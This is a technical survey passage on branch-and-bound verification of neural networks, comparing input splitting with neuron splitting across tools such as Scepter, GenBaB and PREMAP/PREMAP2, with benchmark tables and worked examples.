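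Scepter saves time by doing the work that doesn't depend on the particular box only once. Many of the coefficients in these formulas are always zero, and in convolutional networks many others repeat. The positions of these zeros and repeats depend on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the input region. A general-purpose program works out the pattern again on every call while the GPU sits idle. Scepter works it out once and generates code for that architecture that it reuses for every box. Singh and colleagues prove that this leaves the bounds unchanged in exact arithmetic. In DeepPoly runs across their test networks, the GPU was idle for about one-fourteenth as long as with auto_LiRPA.

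Bisection suits this approach because it analyses the same network millions of times. The main test was lsnc_relu, a competition benchmark with 80 instances and six inputs. Its network combines a controller for a quadrotor drone, a simplified model of how the drone moves, and a Lyapunov function. The properties concern whether the controlled system is stable. Singh and colleagues allowed 25 seconds per instance. They also ran 36 instances from Cersyve, which checks safety certificates for nine control systems, with a 100-second limit.

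| Benchmark | Bounds computed by | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc_relu | auto_LiRPA | 12 of 80 | 0 | 12 |
| lsnc_relu | Scepter | 80 of 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Cersyve | auto_LiRPA | 32 of 36 | 14 | 18 |
| Cersyve | Scepter | 33 of 36 | 15 | 18 |

Singh and colleagues give only the totals for lsnc_relu, but the competition results make it possible to separate proofs from counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA ran out of time, so the 12 that auto_LiRPA solved must be the false ones. Bisection therefore proved all 68 true properties with Scepter but none within the time limit with auto_LiRPA.

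This large difference came from a fairly modest gain in speed. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second, and its throughput was on average 5.42 times that of auto_LiRPA. In a full tree of boxes, that speedup allows fewer than two and a half extra levels of halving, while cutting each of the six inputs once more would take six. The gain mattered because of where the time limit was set. Scepter finished every instance within 19 seconds, so at the average ratio auto_LiRPA would have needed up to about 103 seconds. With a two-minute limit, both might well have solved all 80 instances.

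The limit mattered less on Cersyve, where Scepter was 3.37 times faster on the instances that both solved but proved only one more property.

Singh and colleagues didn't test ReLU splits, so their experiment doesn't show whether input or ReLU splitting is better for lsnc_relu. It does show that input splitting can fail completely because of the program that computes the bounds, even on a problem where input splitting can work. This may have happened to PyRAT, which splits inputs on small problems. In the competition, it proved nothing on lsnc_relu, though it found 8 counterexamples.

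There are also ways to solve this benchmark other than computing bounds faster. Clipping, for instance, helps by reducing the number of boxes. α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, solved all 80 instances in the competition under a similar time limit.

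## Networks with smooth activations: GenBaB and input splitting

The neuron splits so far all cut a ReLU at zero, but many networks use smooth activation functions. The sigmoid, exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. GeLU looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. None of these curves has a straight piece, so these neurons have no active or inactive phase for a verifier to fix.

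Input splitting works unchanged with smooth activations. Its convergence proof needs only a limit on how much each layer can widen a range. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, the same limit as for a ReLU, and the sigmoid's never exceeds 1/4. Once a verifier has straight lines that bound the activation from above and below, it can halve boxes as before. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists the functions for which α,β-CROWN has such lines, including all three activations above, sine, logarithms, multiplication and division.

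### What a cut leaves behind

A neuron split can also tighten the bounds of a smooth network, but it can't make any neuron exact. For example, if the pre-activation z of a tanh neuron ranges over [−2, 2], the two lines that enclose the curve with the least area between them are parallel and about 0.40 apart.

Splitting the range at zero gives two parts. On [0, 2], tanh is concave, so the chord between its endpoints, 0.482z, is a valid lower bound. The largest gap between tanh and this chord is about 0.28, near z = 0.91. Over both parts together, the split reduces the area between the best upper and lower lines by 30 per cent, from 1.59 to 1.12. For a ReLU with the same range, it reduces the area of the triangle from 2 to zero.

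Further cuts shrink the gap between the curve and its chords quickly. If the verifier cuts [0, 2] again at 1, the largest gaps on the two halves are about 0.08 and 0.04. On a range of width w that doesn't cross zero, the gap is at most about 0.1·w², so halving the range divides this bound by four. The gap never reaches zero, so the same neuron may be worth cutting several times on one branch, whereas a ReLU needs at most one split. Cutting can also tighten the relaxation on a range such as [0, 4], where a ReLU would already be stable.

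### Choosing the cut point in advance

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes neuron splitting as typical of piecewise-linear activations, but notes that it has worked on others. Henriksen and Lomuscio's VeriNet, for instance, could already split sigmoid and tanh neurons in 2020. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), Shi, Jin and colleagues extend neuron splitting to almost any function in a network. Their system, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN.

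GenBaB splits the range [l, u] of a neuron's pre-activation z at a point p into [l, p] and [p, u]. It enforces the split with β-CROWN's multipliers, using z − p where a ReLU split uses z. To save time, it doesn't recompute the bounds of the other neurons.

For a ReLU, zero is the only sensible value of p. For other functions, GenBaB chooses the p that minimises what Shi and colleagues call the tightness loss, which is the total area between the upper and lower lines after the cut:

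P(l, u, p) = ∫_l^p (upper₁ − lower₁) dz + ∫_p^u (upper₂ − lower₂) dz.

The lines on each side depend on p, because the verifier draws new ones for each part.

The choice of cut point can matter a lot, as tanh on [0, 4] shows. Suppose the lower line is the chord and the upper line is the tangent at the middle of the range. Without a cut, the area between them is 1.86. Cutting at the midpoint, 2, reduces the total area to 0.59, nearly all of it in the left part because tanh is almost flat beyond 2. Cutting near 1.3 reduces the total to 0.34. Cutting at zero would do nothing, because zero is already an end of the range.

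Solving this small problem for every neuron during the search would take time, so GenBaB solves it beforehand. For functions of one argument, it goes through all pairs of limits between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01 and stores the best cut point for each pair in a table. During the search, it looks up the pair closest to the neuron's limits. If the table gives no valid point, GenBaB cuts the interval in the middle. An imprecise entry can loosen the bounds, but the proof remains valid.

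Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid networks, 55 for tanh, 82 for GeLU and 112 for sine. Shi and colleagues call this time negligible because one table can be used for every property of a network. That is fair when there are many properties to verify, but less so when there is only one. For the most complicated networks they tested, building the table took more than 12 minutes, while the time limit for each property was five minutes.

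### Choosing the neuron

The verifier also has to decide which neuron to cut, and computing the real bound for every candidate would take too long. GenBaB estimates it with a rule called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS):

1. It makes a trial cut on a neuron and draws new lines for the function that follows it. The other neurons' limits stay the same, so the bound calculation from the output back to that function can use stored results.
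2. For each part, this gives a lower bound on the output of the form A·z + c, where z is the neuron's pre-activation.
3. A full calculation would now pass this bound back through all the earlier layers. BBPS takes a shortcut. During its first pass over the network, the verifier saved a lower and an upper formula for z in terms of the inputs, and BBPS substitutes one of them, depending on the sign of A.
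4. It takes the smallest value of the result over the input box as its estimate.

For example, suppose a trial cut gives the bound −0.5z + 1, where z = x1 − x2 + 0.4 and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Substituting for z gives −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.8. Its smallest value is −0.2, so this cut would not complete the proof.

BaBSR's score, by contrast, leaves out the coefficients further back in the network. In this example, it would include the constant 0.8 but not the loss of up to 1 from the inputs.

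### Cutting the factors of a product

Some networks also multiply together two values that both depend on the input. An LSTM, a type of network for sequences, multiplies its stored values by "gates" that control how much of each to keep. Transformers multiply such values when they compute attention.

If x lies in [x_l, x_u] and y in [y_l, y_u], one safe lower bound on their product is the plane

xy ≥ y_l·x + x_l·y − x_l·y_l.

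The error of this plane is (x − x_l)(y − y_l), which is at most the product of the widths of the two ranges. When x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the plane is −x − y − 1. At the corner (1, 1) it equals −3, while the true product is 1, so the error is 4. After a cut at x = 0, the plane for x in [0, 1] is −x, which equals −1 at that corner, so the error is 2. Halving one factor's range halves the largest error, but no finite number of cuts removes it.

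A second lower plane touches the product at the opposite corner, and GenBaB can blend the two with an adjustable weight. It can do the same with the two upper planes.

One value may also feed several functions. In an LSTM, the stored value goes into both a multiplication and a tanh, so one cut on its range tightens both relaxations. GenBaB therefore chooses the cut point that minimises the sum of the losses. For a function of two arguments, the table has to cover four limits instead of two. Shi and colleagues increase the step from 0.01 to 0.1 to keep the table manageable, but it still grows from 4 to 800 megabytes.

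### Results by activation

The main test used twelve fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each pixel could change by up to 1/255 of its full scale, and each property had a time limit of 300 seconds. Shi and colleagues removed the properties that plain bound propagation could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept 100 for each network. The table gives their total results for each activation. "Simple splitting" uses a generalised form of BaBSR's score and always cuts in the middle.

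| Activation | Properties | No splitting | Simple splitting | With BBPS | With BBPS and chosen cut points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 400 | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 200 | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine | 300 | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GeLU | 300 | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

GenBaB proved 558 properties, compared with 271 without splitting. Choosing better neurons accounts for 170 of the additional 287 proofs, and choosing better cut points for only 27. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, the chosen cut points added four proofs in 600 attempts, possibly because small changes to an image produce narrow ranges. Over a narrow range the bend in the curve hardly varies, so the midpoint is already close to the best cut.

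GeLU benefited most from the chosen cut points, with 17 more proofs. It bends mainly around zero, so the midpoint of a lopsided range can easily miss the bend. On the widest GeLU network, BBPS proved 36 properties with midpoint cuts and 39 with the chosen cut points, the same number as simple splitting.

Shi and colleagues show a gain over splitting at midpoints, but they did not test a version that always splits at zero, which is the usual rule for ReLUs.

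The benefit of splitting also depends on how far the pixels can change. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit to 8/255 on the smallest networks, splitting increased the number of proofs from 16 to 37 with sigmoid and from 2 to 22 with sine, but only from 34 to 35 with GeLU. Splitting also added little on eight older MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh, increasing the number of proofs on six of them by at most nine in 100. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were often too loose for splitting to tighten them enough, perhaps because these networks weren't trained to be robust.

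The published results for an earlier method, used as a comparison, include proofs for 96 of 100 images on one of these sigmoid networks. But an attack finds counterexamples for eight of the 100, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

The largest improvement was on vision transformers, which classify images using attention. On four of these networks, GenBaB proved 242 of 300 properties, compared with 22 without splitting. It proved 235 when it split only the ReLUs, so also splitting the products, exponentials and other functions added just seven proofs. LSTMs are a better test of splitting these other functions because they contain no ReLUs. The gain there was modest, from 107 to 118 proofs over three networks.

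GenBaB also handles properties that involve computations outside the network. In one benchmark, a network plans the output of power stations, and the verifier checks the plan against physical constraints that involve sines and products. An attack refuted one of the 23 properties. Of the other 22, α,β-CROWN proved 16 without splitting, 21 by splitting only ReLUs and all 22 with GenBaB.

None of these experiments includes input splitting. This matters little for CIFAR-10 networks, which have 3,072 inputs, but it means the results can't show whether GenBaB or input splitting works better on a smooth network with five inputs.

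### Controllers with few state variables

Input splitting remains the usual choice for neural controllers, whose inputs are the state of a physical system, such as positions and speeds. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first looks for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with a single bound. If both fail, it splits the input box into smaller boxes, bounds tens of thousands of them at once on a GPU, and searches them for counterexamples too.

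The tutorial gives two rules for choosing which input to halve. The first picks the widest input. The second uses the lower bound a·x + b that the verifier has just computed for the box, and picks the input with the largest |a_i|·(u_i − l_i). This resembles ReluVal's product of gradient and width, but uses the slope of a computed bound instead of a range of possible gradients. Li and colleagues usually prefer the second rule, though they note that it isn't always better.

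One reason to split inputs here is that few controllers have more inputs than neurons. A stability property also covers the equations of motion and a Lyapunov function, as in the lsnc_relu benchmark, and a smaller box tightens the bounds on all of them at once. (Neuron splits are possible in these problems too, and Akinwande and colleagues describe both kinds for feedback systems.)

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies input splitting to tanh networks that certify safety. Such a network, called a control barrier function, assigns a number to each state of a system. Every state whose number is at least zero must be safe, and from each of these states some permitted control action must be able to keep the system within the set. Checking these conditions requires bounds on both the network's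 output and its slope. Vertovec and colleagues extend bound propagation to compute both, and they bound the equations of motion above and below with linear functions whose error shrinks as the region gets smaller.

They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and cut a simplex along its longest edge when the bounds on it are inconclusive. They chose this shape because the condition links several state variables, which makes axis-parallel boxes less effective. The table gives their results beside those of dReal, a solver for formulas with nonlinear functions. They have no dReal result for the last two problems.

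| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | none |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | none |

All six networks passed. The number of regions depended little on network size. Four networks have two layers of 64 neurons, yet one of them needed about 2,000 times as many regions as another. The largest network needed only 9,142 regions, although each took longer. Most of the splitting happened where the condition or the barrier function was close to zero, where the margin is smallest.

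Like Shi and colleagues, Vertovec and colleagues tested only one kind of split. Their results show that input splitting works for these tanh networks, but not whether it works better than neuron splitting.

### No final split

Splitting every ReLU leaves a set of exactly linear problems, so ReLU splitting can finish even when the margin is zero. Splitting a smooth activation never makes it exactly linear. For example, a network with two identical neurons, y = tanh(x) − tanh(x), always outputs zero, so the property y ≤ 0 is true with no margin. If the verifier relaxes each neuron separately, its upper bound on y is the gap between the upper and lower lines for tanh. That gap stays above zero on every range of positive width, so neither input splitting nor neuron splitting ever finishes. If the neurons were ReLUs, splitting both at zero would complete the proof.

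Both kinds of split can still give a guarantee up to a tolerance. For input splits, this follows from the earlier argument about shrinking boxes. For neuron splits, suppose the verifier keeps splitting until every pre-activation range is narrow, and enforces all the split constraints exactly. Each neuron's relaxation error is then small, and so is the total error at the output, because the weights can enlarge these errors only by a fixed factor. The verifier therefore ends with either a proof or an input that comes within the tolerance of violating the property.

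The zero margin becomes a practical problem with Lyapunov functions. The function must decrease at every step except at the equilibrium, where the system stays put and the decrease is exactly zero. The margin approaches zero near the equilibrium, so bisection would never finish there. Li and colleagues avoid this by allowing the function to rise slightly, by 10⁻⁶ in their example code. This tolerance is part of the property, so it weakens the proof itself, whereas Charon's tolerance weakens only the reported violations. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) proves its condition only to a chosen accuracy and only outside an excluded set of states.

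No one knows whether any other method could give exact answers for all such networks. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this question to an open problem in logic. The arithmetic of the real numbers, with addition, multiplication and comparison, is decidable, which means that some procedure can settle every statement in it in finite time. Alfred Tarski asked whether this is still true when the exponential function is added, and his question has been open since the 1950s.

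Isac and colleagues prove that the two questions have the same answer for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth activation called NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(z) + 1). One direction is a translation. A sigmoid neuron with input x and output y satisfies

(exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x),

and tanh has a similar equation. A verification problem therefore becomes a statement about real numbers and exponentials, and a procedure for Tarski's problem would solve it.

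The other direction has to build multiplication and exponentials out of neurons. The main step is to obtain the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x),

where σ is the sigmoid. The inverses are allowed because a property can fix a neuron's output and ask for its input. Logarithms turn products into sums, which gives multiplication, and from there Isac and colleagues construct a restricted exponential function that earlier work had shown to be enough. This direction depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the paper shows that solving Tarski's problem would be sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

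*Verisig* (2018) proves that exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their weights. For deeper networks, it shows only that verification is decidable if every constraint is given a small tolerance.

For a property of the form f(x) > 0 over a box, the open question matters only when the smallest output is exactly zero, since bisection with accurate enough arithmetic eventually settles every other case. But a verifier that is still running can't distinguish a margin of zero from a very small one. A fixed tolerance removes this difficulty. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing a network's output range to within a given error is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks, so with a tolerance, smooth activations don't change the problem's complexity class.

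## Preimage approximation: PREMAP's two kinds of split

The verifiers described so far check whether a property holds on a whole region. If it doesn't, the user gets a counterexample but doesn't learn how much of the region is safe. A preimage tool instead works out which inputs lead to a given kind of output. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, it can describe the positions and speeds at which the network pushes left. These inputs are the preimage of the output "push left".

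Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, present a tool that approximates preimages by splitting either inputs or ReLUs. An exact preimage can need a separate piece for every combination of ReLU cases, which is impractical for all but tiny networks. PREMAP returns a union of polytopes (regions with flat sides) that don't overlap. The user can ask for either of two versions:

- An under-approximation lies entirely inside the preimage, so every input in it is certain to give the desired output.
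- An over-approximation contains the whole preimage, so every input outside it is certain not to.

An under-approximation can also prove a quantitative property, for example that the network gives the right output on at least 90 per cent of a region.

### From a bound to a polytope

An ordinary verifier computes a linear bound on the output and then takes its worst value over the input box. PREMAP keeps the bound as a function of the input, because the inputs where the bound satisfies the output condition form a polytope. If there are several conditions, such as one action scoring higher than each of three others, PREMAP computes a bound for each and keeps the inputs where every bound satisfies its condition.

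The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how this works. Suppose the user wants the inputs in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] for which y ≤ 1.5. The exact preimage is the square except for a strip along the edge x1 = 1, with an area of about 3.44 out of 4. The upper bound on the full square is y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 1.5 where x1 ≤ −0.5. The first under-approximation is therefore a rectangle of area 1, which covers 29 per cent of the preimage.

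An over-approximation uses a lower bound on y instead. A ReLU's output is never less than its pre-activation, so y ≥ 2·x1. This means y ≤ 1.5 is possible only where x1 ≤ 0.75. Without any splitting, this gives a rectangle of area 3.5, which is 102 per cent of the preimage's area.

Coverage is the ratio of the polytopes' total volume to the preimage's volume. PREMAP stops when an under-approximation's coverage rises to a target such as 90 per cent, or an over-approximation's falls to a target such as 110 per cent. Until then, it splits the subproblem with the largest gap between the volume of the preimage and the volume of its polytope. It estimates both volumes by running the network on random points. If PREMAP halves the range of x1 in the example, the under-approximation covers all of the preimage in the left half but only 0.25 of 1.44 in the right half, so PREMAP splits the right half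 next.

### When the pieces are the answer

In a yes-or-no proof, the number of subproblems affects only time and memory, because the verifier discards each subproblem once it has proved it. PREMAP, by contrast, outputs its polytopes, so anyone who uses the result has to work with all of them, whether to check if an input lies in the set or to add up the volumes.

On a small network that assigns cars to four parking lots, an exact method needed an average of 13 polytopes and 53 minutes. PREMAP covered about 95 per cent of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 hidden neurons each, the exact method needed 131 polytopes, while PREMAP covered 91 per cent of the preimage with 15.

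Fewer pieces also make it easier to verify a quantitative property rigorously. Every polytope in an under-approximation is supposed to be safe, but its sampled volume is only an estimate. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, computes the exact volume of the polytopes once the estimate reaches the target. The later paper's algorithm relies on the estimate, although its proof of soundness still refers to the exact volume. The difference can matter when the estimate is close to the target. For two controllers, Zhang and colleagues needed to show that the network chose the right action on 90 per cent of the region, and they reported a figure of 90.0 per cent.

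*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) aims for a small set of polytopes that reaches the target coverage with a stated probability. It argues that PREMAP's repeated sampling can limit how well PREMAP scales. Preimage pieces can also be useful in training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a similar enumeration of regions when training a network that certifies safety, to reduce rounds of verification and retraining.

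### Choosing an input or a ReLU

PREMAP uses only one kind of split in each run, and the user chooses it beforehand. Zhang and colleagues recommend input splitting for problems with few inputs and ReLU splitting for problems with many.

PREMAP chooses input splits greedily, by trying to halve each input, computing the polytopes for both halves, and keeping the split with the best score. The earlier version scored a split by the total volume of its two polytopes. This fails when the first bounds are so loose that every polytope is empty. For the condition y ≤ 0.3 in the example, both polytopes have zero area whichever input the tool halves, so every split scores zero.

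PREMAP's newer score also takes into account how close each sampled point comes to satisfying the conditions. If g_i(x) is the lower bound for condition i, which must be at least zero, each half contributes

Σ_j σ(min_i g_i(x_j)),

where the sum runs over the sampled points x_j and σ is the sigmoid. A point just outside the polytope counts for almost as much as one just inside. For under-approximations of three controllers, this change reduced the number of polytopes by an average of 44 per cent and the time by 51 per cent.

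For ReLU splitting, PREMAP picks the unstable ReLU that divides the subproblem most evenly. It runs the sampled points through the network once, counts how many activate each neuron, and chooses the neuron whose count is closest to half the samples. Zhang and colleagues decided against rules such as BaBSR's because those are designed to improve the bound at the worst point, while PREMAP has to improve it over as much of the region as possible.

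The example shows how different these aims are. Splitting the first ReLU more than doubles the coverage. But it leaves the worst bound at 3, in the case where that ReLU is active, so the split makes no progress under a rule based only on the worst point.

| Split of the full square | Area covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29% |
| Halve x2 | 2 | 58% |
| Halve x1 | 2.25 | 65% |
| First ReLU at zero | 2.5 | 73% |

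ReLU splits are harder to turn into polytopes when the neuron is in a deeper layer, because its boundary bends. PREMAP replaces the boundary with a flat plane, and Zhang and colleagues state that any linear function between the neuron's lower and upper formulas is a valid choice. Such a plane keeps the pieces from overlapping, but it can put an input in the wrong case. In the earlier example with z3 = y − 1, the two formulas are x1 − 1 and x1 + 1, so x1 − 0.9 would be allowed. This choice puts the input (0.8, 0) on the inactive side even though z3 is 0.6 there, so a bound that assumes z3 ≤ 0 may not hold for it.

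A safe under-approximation would use the upper formula for the inactive case and the lower formula for the active case. This would leave a strip between the two cases uncovered, like the strip in DCut, until other splits tighten the formulas. Input splits and splits on first-layer ReLUs don't have this problem.

### The comparison on controllers

Zhang and colleagues compared the two options on three reinforcement learning controllers, with a target coverage of 75 per cent. Cartpole balances a pole and has 4 inputs and 128 ReLUs. Lunarlander lands a spacecraft and has 8 inputs and 128 ReLUs. Dubinsrejoin steers an aircraft back into formation and has 8 inputs and 512 ReLUs.

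| Task | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, ReLU splits | Coverage, input splits | Coverage, ReLU splits | Time, input splits | Time, ReLU splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 3 | 106 | 78.0% | 75.3% | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
| Lunarlander | 36 | 134 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 | 226 | 94.5% | 75.0% | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

Both options reached the target on every task, but input splitting needed far fewer polytopes. Zhang and colleagues report that it also generally needed fewer iterations, and they attribute the difference to the fact that one input split can fix several ReLUs at once, as it does in Marabou and Venus. They don't list the number of iterations, but each split adds at most one polytope, so ReLU splitting must have made at least 225 splits on Dubinsrejoin.

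Input splitting still took more than twice as long on Lunarlander. With eight inputs, the greedy rule computes 16 trial polytopes for every split, while choosing a ReLU takes only one pass over the samples. Total time per polytope was about 1 second for input splitting and 0.1 seconds for ReLU splitting. Input splitting is therefore faster only if it reduces the number of polytopes by a factor of more than about nine, and here the factor was less than four.

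### Why the greedy rule fails on images

With MNIST's 784 inputs, the greedy rule would compute 1,568 trial polytopes for every split. Zhang and colleagues explain that computing these in parallel can easily exceed a GPU's memory, and that choosing the best one takes even longer. A rule that needed less computation to choose inputs would avoid this problem, but halving one pixel's range would still achieve little.

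They therefore used ReLU splits for an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, aiming to cover 75 per cent of the images that the network classifies correctly when every pixel can change by a given amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested adding β-CROWN's multipliers, which PREMAP adjusts to increase the polytope's volume.

| Permitted change | Without multipliers | With multipliers |
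|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 polytopes, 100%, 3 s | 2 polytopes, 100%, 3 s |
| 0.07 | 247 polytopes, 75%, 131 s | 40 polytopes, 76%, 29 s |
| 0.08 | 522 polytopes, 75%, 306 s | 290 polytopes, 75%, 218 s |
| 0.09 | 733 polytopes, 17%, 507 s | 563 polytopes, 75%, 366 s |

The multipliers made the largest difference at 0.09, where PREMAP missed the target without them. They hardly affected over-approximations, for which the best multiplier values PREMAP found were almost always close to zero.

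For a permitted change of 0.04, α,β-CROWN could not decide within a 300-second limit whether the classifier was robust. PREMAP took three seconds to cover the whole region with two polytopes, up to sampling error. But these are different tasks, because a tiny region of misclassified images would disprove robustness even if random samples missed it and PREMAP's estimated coverage was 100 per cent.

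### PREMAP2

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, designed for larger inputs and convolutional networks. Its main algorithm splits only on ReLU neurons, so PREMAP2 doesn't mix the two kinds of split either.

The most important change is to the rule for choosing a neuron. An evenly balanced split may do little to tighten the bounds, so PREMAP2 estimates how much relaxation error each neuron causes. When a ReLU's pre-activation z is negative, its true output is zero, and any effect that the bound attributes to z is an error. If A is the coefficient of z in the bound on the network's output, the size of this error is |A·z|. PREMAP2 adds up four scores, each scaled by its largest value:

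- the average error over the samples for which z is negative, with weight 1
- the total error over the negative part of the range, with weight 0.75
- the error at the lower limit l, with weight 0.5
- the height of the relaxation triangle at zero, −ul/(u − l), with weight 0.25

Björklund and colleagues chose these weights by trying random combinations of ten scores and measuring how quickly coverage improved. PREMAP's balance score was associated with slower progress. They tuned the weights on the same kinds of tasks they later used to compare the tools, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on other problems.

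PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a subproblem has too few. According to Björklund and colleagues, the original PREMAP draws all its samples at the start and divides them at every split. Ten even splits would leave each subproblem with about one in a thousand of the samples, too few for a reliable volume estimate. This is one reason PREMAP favoured balanced splits. With 2,000 samples, PREMAP2's 90 per cent confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most tasks.

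After a ReLU split, PREMAP2 also uses the split condition to tighten the bounds on neurons in earlier layers and on the inputs, much as clipping does. When computing an under-approximation, it can skip a subproblem that contains no sampled point from the preimage, losing little or no coverage. A yes-or-no verifier couldn't do this, because the skipped part might contain the only counterexample.

Björklund and colleagues switched off one change at a time and found that the new scores helped under-approximations most, followed by the shortcuts. The tighter ranges had only a small effect because computing them took extra time, especially in convolutional networks.

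They tested PREMAP2 against the original PREMAP on the same controllers, using ReLU splits for both and a ten-minute limit. The table compares their results with those Zhang and colleagues obtained using input splits. The two sets of results came from different machines, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Task | PREMAP, input splits | PREMAP, ReLU splits | PREMAP2, ReLU splits |
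|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76% in 31 s | 27% after 600 s | 78% in 21 s |
| Lunarlander | 75% in at most 76 s | 49% after 600 s | 75% in 30 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 75% in 183 s | 0% after 600 s | 47% after 596 s |

The input regions here are larger than in the earlier comparison, and the original ReLU splitting failed on all three tasks. PREMAP2 reached the target on Cartpole and Lunarlander about as quickly as input splitting, or faster. Much of input splitting's advantage on these two tasks therefore came from PREMAP's weak ReLU splitting method. On Dubinsrejoin, which has four times as many ReLUs, input splitting still did better.

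For images, Björklund and colleagues used GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, and let every pixel in a small patch take any colour. The patches ranged from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, leaving 27 to 108 input values free. They compared both versions of PREMAP with ProbSpec, a preimage tool that splits only inputs. The table shows how often each tool reached 90 per cent coverage within ten minutes, excluding cases that needed no splitting.

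| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 32% | 79% | 4% |
| Convolutional | 30% | 68% | 5% |

ProbSpec's results suggest that input splitting is already difficult with a few dozen free inputs, although the tools also differ in other ways.

ReLU splitting can also be better when there are few inputs, if the network is small enough. Björklund and colleagues estimated how often two networks predict a high income for men and for women, weighting the inputs by how common they are. The smaller network has three inputs and two hidden neurons. PREMAP2 split both neurons, which removed all relaxation error, and its lower and upper estimates for men were both 0.695. ProbSpec's boxes left a gap, from 0.678 to 0.688. But sampling made PREMAP2's estimates vary by about 0.015 between runs, which is more than the width of ProbSpec's gap.

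The larger network has five inputs and 15 hidden neurons. PREMAP2 finished in about 35 seconds and computed a rate of 0.511 to 0.532 for women and 0.669 to 0.685 for men. ProbSpec timed out after ten minutes with ranges of 0.464 to 0.554 and 0.633 to 0.708. The fairness test allowed a difference of at most 0.15. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the network fails the test, but PREMAP2's ranges allow a difference anywhere from 0.137 to 0.174, so the network could pass or fail. ProbSpec's ranges allow an even wider span, from 0.079 to 0.244.

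## Choosing an input or a neuron at every step

PREMAP's user picks one kind of split for the whole run, but a verifier can also choose at each subproblem. Lu and Kumar pointed out in 2019 that either kind can be used at any branching step. To choose, the verifier needs a score that ranks inputs against neurons, such as VeriNet's DeepSplit score. Two systems from 2026, BernBRS and CLIPPER, use such a score.

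### Comparing an input with a neuron

Scores for inputs and scores for neurons usually measure different things. BaBSR scores a ReLU by estimating how much splitting it would change the output bound, whereas DPNeurifyFV scores an input by adding up how much splitting it would narrow the ranges of unstable neurons. Each score can rank candidates of the same type, but an input that scores 3 is not necessarily a better choice than a ReLU that scores 2.

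A score can also undervalue inputs if it leaves out the neurons that become stable when an input is split. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), which presents a method for checking whether two networks are equivalent, adds an estimate of this indirect benefit to an estimate of the split's direct effect on the output bound.

The two kinds of split can also need different amounts of computation. Ferrari and colleagues divide the expected improvement from each split by the computation they expect it to need, and choose the split with the highest ratio. They split only ReLUs, but the rule works with any estimate of computation. If halving an input is expected to improve the bound by 0.2 and take one millisecond, while splitting a ReLU is expected to improve it by 0.5 and take five, then halving the input gives twice as much improvement per millisecond.

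A verifier that always chooses the split with the best next bound can run forever, even if it computes that bound exactly. This can happen with the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) and the property y ≤ 2, when the verifier picks the split with the lowest upper bound on y in its worse case. On the full square, halving either input lowers the bound from 3 to 8/3, while splitting either ReLU leaves one case at 3. If the verifier halves x1, it proves the left half and keeps the right half, where x1 is in [0, 1]. There, halving x1 gives 2.4, halving x2 gives 2.5, and splitting a ReLU still doesn't lower the bound. The same ranking holds on every thinner strip along the edge x1 = 1, so the verifier keeps halving x1. Because it never halves x2, it never reaches the small corner boxes where one ReLU split would be enough.

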